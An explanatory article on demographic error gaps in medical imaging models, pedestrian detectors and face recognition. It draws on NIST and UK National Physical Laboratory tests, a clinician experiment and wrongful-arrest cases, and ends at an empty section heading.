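The racial comparison probably includes very few Black patients. About 5% of the X-rays in the full CheXpert collection come from Black patients. If the test set has the same mix, it contains about 36 such X-rays, of which perhaps half are from women and only some show the finding. The reported p-values go as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which is implausible for a sample this size. The researchers probably got these values by treating 1,000 random resamples of the same X-rays as separate observations. Averaging the results of three radiologists also smooths out chance differences that remain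 in a single model's results.

The researchers found similar patterns in larger collections. In MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero wrongly cleared women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more often than other patients. The underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. The researchers also examined 48 findings in PadChest, a Spanish collection in which physicians had labelled 39,053 of the images by hand. Miss rates differed by more than 5 percentage points between the sexes for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45.

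Some of the gaps are much less certain than they appear. For multiple lung nodules, the reported difference between men and women is 24.1 points, with an interval of 22.5 to 26.0, but there were only 102 cases. Even if half were women, the margin of error should be roughly 17 points in either direction. The large age differences are more convincing because they recur across many findings and several hospitals, though they could still reflect differences in disease rates or severity as well as the model.

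Training on reports instead of labels did not clearly help or harm fairness. The researchers compared CheXzero with a conventional network of about the same accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR, the dataset it was trained on, while the conventional network generally had smaller gaps on the four datasets from elsewhere. Naming the patient's group in the sentence, as in "The female patient has pneumonia", narrowed some gaps but not those for pneumonia.

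### Skin disease across skin tones

In dermatology, the usual obstacle is a shortage of images of dark skin with a confirmed diagnosis. To help fill this gap, Daneshjou and colleagues built a test set called Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), described in *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021). DDI has 656 images of 570 Stanford patients, according to *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026). Biopsies confirmed every diagnosis, and dermatologists sorted the patients into three bands of skin tone using the Fitzpatrick scale.

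Leading skin models had AUCs 29% to 40% lower on DDI than in their original tests. A model that originally scored 0.90 would score between 0.54 and 0.64 on DDI, not far from the 0.50 expected from guessing. Daneshjou and colleagues traced the decline to dark skin and uncommon diseases, and DDI includes many images of both.

The 29% to 40% doesn't measure the gap between light and dark skin, because the original tests also used different cameras, diseases and patients. Every harmless lesion in DDI had looked worrying enough for a doctor to justify a biopsy, which probably makes the set harder for everyone. Differences like these can lower performance substantially. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) cites an international skin-imaging contest in which the best program's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across diseases) fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a set meant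 to resemble ordinary practice more closely.

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) is a better guide to the skin-tone gap itself. It pooled published results and found that AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin.

Training methods designed to handle unusual groups could not close the gaps on DDI unless the training data were diverse. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that fine-tuning (training an existing model further on chosen images) reduced the difference in performance between skin tones. This suggests that the models were trained on too few images of dark skin, and that disease isn't simply harder to diagnose from photographs of darker skin.

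The results for sex and age are more mixed. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) drew on 35,884 images from the ISIC archive to train networks on seven mixes of patients, from all male to all female. They kept the numbers of cancers and harmless lesions equal and tested every network on a balanced set.

Networks trained on only men, or on 95% men, did better on men. Those trained on equal numbers of men and women, or on 95% women, did about equally well on both sexes. A shortage of women in the training data therefore did more harm than a shortage of men. Raumanns and colleagues cite an earlier test that found no significant difference between the sexes in the performance of a commercial program trained on over 150,000 images, mostly of men. They suggest that a very large dataset may contain enough images of the smaller group.

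For age, by contrast, networks were most accurate for patients aged 50 or under, and accuracy generally fell with age, whether the training data contained mostly younger patients, mostly older patients or equal numbers. The researchers suspect that wrinkles and pigment changes in older skin hide the signs of cancer. The comparison may understate how much adding older patients could help, because the training set weighted towards them had 2,348 images, while the one weighted towards younger people had 4,740.

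Raumanns and colleagues then tested the networks on smartphone photographs from Brazil and on a collection of images taken with a dermatologist's magnifier. The networks performed worse on both than on ISIC, and the gaps between the sexes were smaller. A fairness gap measured on one collection may therefore be a poor estimate of the gap on another. They ran no significance tests, so small differences in results between their training mixes deserve little weight.

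Models that discuss skin images have similar problems. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025), dermatologists reviewed answers from one such model, SkinGPT-4, on 300 cases. They judged its diagnoses, how informative it was, and how useful it would be to doctors and patients. Results on these measures differed by 0.10 to 0.15 between the lightest and darkest skin.

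*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) presents a newer model as a fairer alternative. The model's accuracy for the worst-off skin-tone group on Fitz17k, a public collection of skin photographs, was 41.4%. The paper also reports a fivefold improvement over standard models in its lowest accuracy on DDI, but accuracy can still be poor after a fivefold improvement if it was very low to begin with. SkinGPT-R1 and the older model are both specialised for skin, so these results don't show how well the general-purpose models of late 2026 diagnose disease on dark skin.

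### Pedestrians

Pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars make a simpler version of the same error when they miss someone in the road. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that detectors performed clearly worse on children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. Annotators judged the pedestrians' age and sex, leaving out anyone very small in the picture or largely hidden. Skin tone labels came only from the American images. The table gives the average share of each group that the detectors missed.

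| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The relative difference was greatest in some of the best detectors. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children overall. Li and colleagues think this is mainly because children take up fewer pixels, and the people the detectors missed did tend to be small in the image. Comparing children with adults who appear the same size would test this explanation better. The night-time figures cover only 71 children, but the gap is too big to be due to chance. Even the best detectors missed 24 of these children (34%, with an interval of 24% to 45%), compared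 with about 7% of adults.

The evidence on skin tone is less clear. Average miss rates for lighter- and darker-skinned people are almost equal by day, but the detectors differ. Three of the four general-purpose object detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points, while none of the four specialised pedestrian detectors showed a significant difference. At night, the miss rates for darker-skinned pedestrians are based on only 119 people. One detector missed 3 of them, which is compatible with a true miss rate of 1% to 7%.

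*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested another detector on FACET, using 1,000 images for each shade on the Monk scale. The detector generally did better on lighter-skinned people by one measure, but there was no significant difference by a second measure. It got worse for every skin tone as the researchers darkened the images.

These error rates are for single images. They don't translate directly into collision rates, because a car has many frames in which to detect a pedestrian, and often other sensors too. But a child who is hard to detect in one frame is likely to be hard to detect in the next, so extra frames help less than they would if the misses were independent. A manufacturer would need to measure how late the whole system detects children, especially in the dark, and whether the car can still stop in time.

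## Measuring false matches in face recognition by group

The pedestrian detectors' misses were false negatives. In face recognition, the more serious error is often a false positive, or false match, because a police search that matches two strangers can turn an innocent person into a suspect. *Gender Shades* didn't measure false matches.

Face recognition software does two main jobs. A one-to-one check compares two photos to decide whether they show the same person, as when a border gate compares a photo of a traveller with the one in their passport. A one-to-many search compares one photo, the probe, with a gallery of stored photos, such as police mugshots.

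For both jobs, a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers. The software compares two lists to produce a similarity score, then checks that score against the threshold. The score is not a probability, and each developer uses its own scale, so a threshold of 0.8 in one product is not equivalent to 0.8 in another.

Most systems use one threshold for everybody because the group of the person in the photo is unknown. Suppose that the scores of pairs of strangers in group A follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold is 4.75. About one pair in a million reaches it. If strangers in group B score one point higher on average, with the same spread, about one pair in 11,000 reaches it, nearly 90 times as many. A modest shift has such a large effect because operators set thresholds far out in the tail, where few pairs of strangers score.

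The measured rate also depends on which strangers the tester compares. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) cites a US government study of a leading commercial algorithm in which pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as pairing people at random. A buyer should therefore ask how a developer chose the pairs behind an advertised error rate.

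### How a large gallery multiplies the error rate

Let f be the false match rate for a single comparison, and N the number of people in the gallery who are similar to the person in the probe, meaning that they belong to the same demographic group. If the person isn't in the gallery, a search avoids a false alarm only if all N comparisons avoid a false match. So

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)^N

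With N = 10,000, a false match rate of one in a million gives a 1% chance of a false alarm, while a rate of one in ten thousand gives a 63% chance. A police force could work with the first rate but would find the second very hard to manage, even though both sound negligible for a single comparison.

When a system compares a face with N people at a false match rate of f, the chance of a false alarm is roughly N × f, as long as that product is small. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit, gives the example of a casino that searches for 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, one visitor in 2,000 triggers a false alarm, or five a day if 10,000 people visit. If the rate were 100 times higher for one group, about one in 20 of its members would trigger a false alarm.

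The formula counts only similar people because false matches mostly happen within a group. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides updated in December 2025, estimates that two people from different groups are perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely to produce a false match than two from the same group. To include everybody, a tester can add up the contributions of all the groups in the gallery:

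false alarm rate for group i ≈ n₁f_i1 + n₂f_i2 + ...

Here n₁ is the number of people from group 1 in the gallery, and f_i1 is the rate at which members of group i falsely match members of group 1. In an example from the slides, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women, one in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. The false alarm rate is about 20% for women (18% by the exact formula) and 0.8% for men, although women are the minority in the gallery. If staff search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the gallery, they should expect about 200 false alarms for women and 8 for men.

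NIST warns that some algorithms don't follow this formula. Many compare the probe with every photo in the gallery, but some adjust each score based on the other scores in the same search. Others organise the gallery so that a search can skip most of it. With some of these algorithms, the false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. Testers therefore can't safely predict search results from one-to-one tests, and should run the searches.

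Some police systems have no threshold and return a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, for every search. If the person isn't in the gallery, all 50 are wrong. The false alarm rate is then 100% for every group, so it can't show any difference between groups, and the outcome depends on the people who review the faces.

### NIST's 2019 study

Grother and colleagues ran the largest of the tests described here, using 189 algorithms from 99 developers and 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos were US mugshots and pictures from visa files, applications for immigration benefits, and border-crossing cameras. The mugshots had records of race. For the other photos, the researchers used country of birth instead and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

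False positive rates were often 10 to more than 100 times higher for some groups than for others. In the good-quality application photos, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. With most algorithms, women had two to five times as many false positives as men in one-to-one checks. Rates were also higher for children and old people.

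False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, but even differences of this size can matter. A rise in the false negative rate from 1% to 3% would delay two more travellers in every hundred, whereas a rise in the false match rate from one in a million to one in ten thousand would hardly matter for a single passport check. That hundredfold rise matters most when someone searches a big gallery.

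The ranking of groups by false negatives depended on the type of photo. In mugshots, which police take under standard lighting, Black people had the fewest false negatives, and Asian people and American Indians had more. In border crossing photos, which are taken in worse conditions, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more. Grother and colleagues caution that the mugshot result might reflect the years between a person's two photos, since ageing strongly affects false negatives.

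Results also varied with where the developer was based. Some algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. Algorithms developed in the United States had similarly high false positive rates for Asian, African American and native groups in one-to-one matching, according to NIST's announcement of the study.

NIST tested one-to-many searches on 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found more false positives for African American women. But some developers, including the French company Idemia, supplied algorithms that showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Several of these algorithms were also among the most accurate, so a buyer may not have to give up accuracy to get more even results.

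Grother and colleagues also criticise how academic studies usually report such tests. Many compare groups' false negative rates at the same false positive rate, which amounts to giving each group its own threshold. A real system has one threshold, so these studies do not show the differences in false positives that people would experience.

### NIST's current results

NIST still tests new algorithms and publishes results by group. Its *FRTE Demographics* leaderboard covers one-to-one checks, and its tables date from March 2025. It compares 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. For each algorithm, NIST sets a threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, then lists the groups with the best and worst results.

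An overall rate that low can hide a very high rate for a particular group. For an Innovatrics algorithm set to the same overall rate, the slides give a false match rate of about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. All of the photos were good frontal portraits. If the algorithm searched a gallery by comparing a new photo with each stored photo separately, a gallery that included just 72 Nigerian women over 65 would create a 63% chance of a false match for another woman from that group.

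The leaderboard also condenses the 50 rates into single figures. One is the worst group's rate divided by the geometric mean of all the rates:

max(f₁, ..., f_n) / (f₁ × f₂ × ... × f_n)^(1/n)

A ratio of 1 means every group has the same false match rate. The ratio is useful for comparing algorithms, but it doesn't show how high the rates are. An algorithm with rates between one in a billion and one in ten million would score badly and might still cause almost no false alarms. A buyer needs to know the highest false match rate as well as the ratio.

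In the one-to-many tests described in the December 2025 slides, NIST used good-quality application photos to search a gallery of 727,975 border photos of about 350,000 people. It set the threshold to give East European women a false alarm rate of 0.2%. One algorithm's rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, so about 40% of searches for East Asian women who weren't in the gallery returned somebody else. Another algorithm kept every group's rate to no more than 3 times the rate for East European women.

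The make-up of the gallery accounts for part of this gap. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had about 3.4 times as many chances to go wrong. Dividing 200 by 3.4 leaves a gap of about 60 times per comparison. (This simple division understates the gap, because N × f is no longer small when the false alarm rate is 40%. The full formula gives about 76.)

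False alarm rates can understate the gap between two groups when the group with more false matches per comparison is a small part of the gallery. In an example from NIST, the false alarm rate for West African women was about 19 times the rate for East European women. The gallery held only 10,675 West African women, and their false match rate per comparison was about 50 times as high. The same algorithm could produce a much larger gap in false alarms in Lagos, where most of the gallery would probably be West African.

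The gallery's make-up also makes the more even algorithm hard to judge. If it had the same false match rate for every group and followed the formula, it would still produce 3.4 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for East European women on this gallery. A ratio of 3 could therefore arise without any weakness on East Asian faces. NIST says the table is useful for comparing algorithms on this gallery, but its figures don't carry over to other galleries.

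NIST advises operators to set the threshold based on the group with the most false alarms. This protects that group, but a higher threshold also causes more misses, and those may not be spread evenly across groups either.

### The algorithm in the UK police database

Police forces across the UK can search about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. Officers run about 25,000 searches a month, after a crime, to identify a face from a source such as CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The database's face recognition algorithm is made by the German company Cognitec. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test the algorithm, and published the results in December 2025. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, police were using a version from 2020, and Cognitec had updated the software several times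 since.

The National Physical Laboratory's full report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes a test with 401 volunteers, most from agencies for actors and extras and the rest from the police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photos, with about 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men). The equal group sizes avoid the complication in NIST's gallery, so differences in false alarms between the groups should come mainly from the algorithm and the particular volunteers.

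The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had a photo in the gallery. With no threshold, the right person ranked first in all but three of these searches. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who had no photo there, so any match was a false alarm. The table shows how the results changed with the threshold.

| Threshold | True matches found | False alarms: white | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
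|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At 0.80, the differences between white volunteers and the other two groups, and between Black women and Black men, were statistically significant, but the difference between Asian and Black volunteers was not. Sex mattered much less in the other groups. Asian men had a slightly higher rate than Asian women (5.3% against 3.0%), though this could be due to chance. A buyer who saw only the overall rates of 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men would not have known that almost one in ten searches for Black women produced a false match.

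The size of the gap depends heavily on the threshold and on whether the gap is expressed as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black volunteers was about 140 times the rate for white volunteers. At 0.70 it was only 4.4 times as high, but the difference had grown from 5 percentage points to 39. The ratio of 140 is also very imprecise, because the white volunteers' rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, which suggests that it comes from a single false match. The rate for Black women is more reliable, but it comes from 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

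Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false alarms but created a gap between groups in missed matches. The algorithm then found 98% of true matches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. In a criminal investigation, a miss may benefit a suspect and harm the victim, so it isn't obvious which group this gap would disadvantage.

The report doesn't give the threshold police used. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the police setting the algorithm returned the true match, if there was one, in over 99% of searches. It also says that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups. On the laboratory's photos, the algorithm found 99% of true matches only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. If the summary's figure comes from those photos, police were working in the range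 where the gaps between groups were large, and the Home Office's wording somewhat understates them.

The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test gallery, so the test percentages can't simply be applied to police searches. If Cognitec's algorithm follows NIST's formula and the mix of groups were the same, a false alarm rate of 0.04% in the test would become about 4% in the database, and 5.5% would approach 100%. The mix is certainly different, so these figures are not estimates of the actual rates.

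### Who ends up on the list

In a search after a crime, a false match directly harms the person wrongly returned from the gallery, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the probe. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted the wrongly returned people by group. When it searched equally for all six groups with a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and white men 4%.

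Police don't search for all groups equally, so the laboratory recalculated the figures as if searches had the same demographic mix as arrests in England and Wales. White men then made up 29% of the top false candidates and Black women 9%. The laboratory concludes that who police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. That is true of the totals, since the share of white men rose sevenfold. But white men accounted for 69% of the arrests and Black women for 1%, so Black women still appeared about nine times as often as their share of searches would suggest. This calculation uses the balanced test gallery, and with fewer Black women in the gallery, the algorithm would have fewer of them to return by mistake.

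### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought an algorithm from Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports a test of the new algorithm on the same volunteers and almost the same gallery. True matches scored 3,981 or more and strangers scored 3,051 or less, so any threshold between those scores would have found every true match without false alarms.

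A perfect score can't reveal differences between groups, so the laboratory also tested thresholds that were deliberately too low. The table shows the results at one of these thresholds alongside Cognitec's results at a similar overall rate.

| False alarms | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
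| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Idemia's false alarms were spread much more evenly across groups, and the remaining differences at this threshold weren't statistically significant. This is better evidence of an improvement than the perfect score, because it comes from a threshold at which the algorithm had started to make errors. When the threshold was set too high, the algorithm missed true matches at different rates across groups. At a threshold where it found 95% of true matches overall, it found 90% for Black women and 95% for Black men.

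The test produced no false alarms in about 590 searches for Black women without a photo in the gallery, which is too few searches to show that there would be none in use. If the searches were independent, this result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.5%. But they came from only 60 women, and a woman who resembles someone in the gallery will probably do so in all of her photos. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to only 60 independent searches, and the limit is about 5%.

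The photos were also easier to match than those police often have. The volunteers' faces were in focus and fully visible, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas a CCTV image may show a small, blurred face from above. The laboratory notes that poorer images change the scores, so police may need a different threshold for them. A gallery of 19 million would contain more lookalikes, which could close the gap between the scores of strangers and true matches.

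The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says officials will use these results and other evidence to choose the settings, and will monitor the algorithm in use. They planned to start operational testing in early 2026.

The Metropolitan and South Wales police use an algorithm made by the Japanese company NEC for their own searches. It had done similarly well in an earlier test by the laboratory. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a police summary, reports no variation between groups for searches made after a crime.

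### When a test is too small to find a gap

The National Physical Laboratory's newest test, reported in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), covers live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. The software analysed video of the same volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff. The laboratory used a watchlist of 180,000 photos, far more than police normally use, to produce enough false alarms to study. It then divided the false alarm rate by 10 to predict the rate for a list of 18,000, and by 100 for a list of 1,800, applying the N × f approximation in reverse.

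At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software recognised 89% of volunteers who were on the list. Its seven false alarms involved one Black woman, one Black man and one Asian man. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups and judged the algorithm equitable at this setting. With only three people affected, though, the test could have missed a large difference. At a threshold of 50, ten people had false alarms, and the difference was statistically significant. The rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for white volunteers.

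Treating a non-significant difference as equitable makes an algorithm more likely to pass when the test is small, because small tests often miss real gaps. The laboratory applied the same rule to Cognitec's algorithm, whose false alarm rate at 0.85 was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white volunteers. A better rule would count an algorithm as equitable only if the test can rule out a gap large enough to matter.

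The laboratory's other rule for live recognition is more useful. It compares the highest false alarm rate of any group with police guidance that the rate should usually be below 1 in 1,000. At a threshold of 50, the predicted rate for Black women is about 1 in 375 with 18,000 people on the watchlist, which fails the rule, and 1 in 3,700 with 1,800 people, which passes. Shortening the list does not change the relative gap between groups, and the standard error of the estimate for Black women is more than half the estimate itself.

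### Separating the possible causes

False positives and false negatives seem to have different causes. According to NIST, false positives vary between groups when an algorithm gives pairs of strangers in one group higher similarity scores than pairs in another, which can happen when a group is under-represented in the training images. The gaps appear even in excellent portraits. Blurred or badly lit photos might widen or narrow them, depending on the algorithm.

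False negatives depend much more on the photo than false matches do. A camera that underexposes dark skin loses detail, which makes it harder to match two photos of the same person. Overexposing fair skin has the same effect, as does a fixed camera that photographs very tall or short people at an angle. Better lighting could therefore reduce false negatives for people with dark skin without reducing false matches between them.

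Some Chinese algorithms have low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which fits the training explanation because developers in China probably train on more East Asian faces. But a developer's location is only a rough guide to its training data, which NIST didn't see. Patrick Grother, who led the 2019 study, called the results "an encouraging sign" that more diverse data might help, but stressed that the study hadn't examined causes. The 2025 slides go further and attribute the gaps both to a lack of diverse training data and to developers not training their algorithms to equalise false positives.

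Training data may not explain every gap. NIST says that false positives arise mainly because two faces are anatomically similar. Identical twins are the extreme case, and the volunteers in the UK tests included a pair whose photos got a similarity score as high as two photos of one person normally get. Young children's faces may also be harder to tell apart than adults', regardless of the training data. Some search algorithms use the gallery to even out false alarms, so a developer may be able to shrink a gap without changing the training data.

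NIST and the National Physical Laboratory both tested finished algorithms, so neither could determine how much training data contributes to the differences in false matches between groups. Grother and colleagues didn't retrain any of the algorithms or relate the errors to skin tone. To measure that contribution, a researcher would have to train the same algorithm on different mixes of faces, keep everything else the same, and measure false matches at one threshold for all groups.

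## What happens when doctors, police and shops act on the errors

A false match or a missed disease usually harms someone only after a person acts on it. Organisations that use these models often defend them by saying a human reviews every output. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey quote the Home Office as saying there is "human involvement in every step of the process" when British police search for a face.

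How much this protects people depends on how often the reviewer accepts a wrong output:

harmful errors in a group = wrong outputs for that group × share of them the reviewer accepts

Suppose a model makes 10 errors per 1,000 people in group A and 40 in group B. A reviewer who catches half of each group's errors leaves 5 in group A and 20 in group B. That halves the harm, but group B still suffers four times as much as group A. If group B's errors are also harder to spot, the gap is more than fourfold.

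### Doctors given biased advice

The best test of this defence in medicine is an experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

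The clinicians first judged two cases without a model's advice, and were right 73.0% of the time. They then judged six cases with advice, three from an ordinary model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the clinicians also saw the model's heat map for each X-ray. The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points.

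| Advice | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Each patient required three judgements, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake for every three patients. The bad advice led clinicians into these mistakes even though they had the patients' histories and laboratory results.

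For the model that relied on age, the heat maps highlighted low bone density outside the lungs, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the model. When the advice was biased, adding heat maps improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That range includes no benefit, but also a recovery of more than half of the loss, so the study doesn't prove that heat maps are useless.

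On these figures, a biased model could look helpful on average. Suppose the advice is ordinary for 90% of patients and biased for the other 10%, and clinicians respond as they did in the experiment. Overall accuracy rises by 0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3, or about 1.5 points, while accuracy for the smaller group falls by 11.3 points.

Results in real clinics may be better or worse than in the survey. The participants were fairly young, had no real patients at stake, and saw too few cases to learn when to distrust a model. A clinician with months of experience might become more sceptical or might stop checking. The biased models were also probably cruder than most real ones. *The Hospitalist* reports that most of the loss in accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed more diseases that patients didn't have. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about underdiagnosis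 than about overdiagnosis.

Later research also gives little reason to rely on heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons worked through the three conditions in that order, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias in their design.

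A model that helps everyone can still widen a gap between groups. Groh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, found that a model's suggestions made both dermatologists and generalists more accurate, but widened the generalists' gap in accuracy between light and dark skin. As an invented example, if accuracy rises from 20% to 30% on light skin and from 16% to 22% on dark skin, the gap doubles from 4 points to 8. Withdrawing the model would then narrow the gap but make diagnoses less accurate for both groups.

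None of these experiments followed real patients. The chest X-ray and skin studies that found gaps between groups tested models on stored images, and the models' answers didn't affect anyone's treatment. The claim that biased vision models harm patients is therefore mostly an inference with three steps: models miss more disease in some groups, clinicians tend to follow bad advice, and untreated disease gets worse. Each step is plausible, and good evidence supports the first two, but these studies don't document any injuries from a deployed tool.

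The lack of documented cases isn't strong evidence that patients are safe. If a model misses a patient's pneumonia, the patient may never learn that a model read the X-ray, and doctors working alone miss pneumonia too. Someone arrested for a crime committed hundreds of miles away is much more likely to find out what went wrong.

### From a photograph to an arrest

When British police search for a match after a crime, the software lists the most similar images in the database, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office. An operator verifies a match and passes it to the investigating officers. American police follow a broadly similar process, although the rules vary between departments.

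The arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, shows how an error can pass through several people. Kashmir Hill traced it in the 2020 *New York Times* article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*. In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A security contractor, who hadn't been in the shop, reviewed the video and sent police a copy. Five months later, an examiner at the Michigan State Police searched a state photo database using a still from the video, then sent Detroit police a report with Williams's driving licence photo. The report carried a warning that the match was only a lead and wasn't grounds for an arrest.

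Detroit police then put the licence photo in a line-up of six and showed it to the contractor, who picked Williams. They used that identification to get a warrant, arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The line-up added little to the evidence from the software's match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor knew the thief only from that same video.

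Even a real eyewitness would have this problem, because a search of millions of photos is likely to turn up an innocent person who looks like the culprit. Suppose that after a search there is a 10% chance that the suspect is guilty, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, a positive identification multiplies the odds of guilt by 6 and raises the probability to 40%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, it multiplies the odds by 1.2 and raises the probability to only 12%. These numbers are invented, but with any realistic ones, an identification would be weaker evidence when innocent suspects look like the culprit. Fingerprints, phone records and alibis are better checks because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

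Police have sometimes made matters worse by breaking accepted practice and making suggestive remarks that led witnesses to confirm the face recognition software's result, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

In other cases, police had evidence that should have stopped the arrest. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. The software matched Christopher Gatlin to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and police arrested him without corroborating evidence. He spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit, and took two years to clear his name.

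CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He said he had been more than 300 miles away at the time, but police rejected his alibi because of a face recognition match. The authorities later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union against the police department and others. According to the complaint, officers let the software "stand in for an investigation". McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes wrongful arrests there to police who treated a list of candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

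The Federation of American Scientists argues that a human check alone can't be enough. Face recognition software is often more accurate than people, and it tends to make mistakes on the hardest comparisons, which people are also likely to get wrong. This is a good reason not to rely on an officer looking at the same two photos again, but it doesn't apply to an officer who finds out where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

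### How many wrongful arrests there have been

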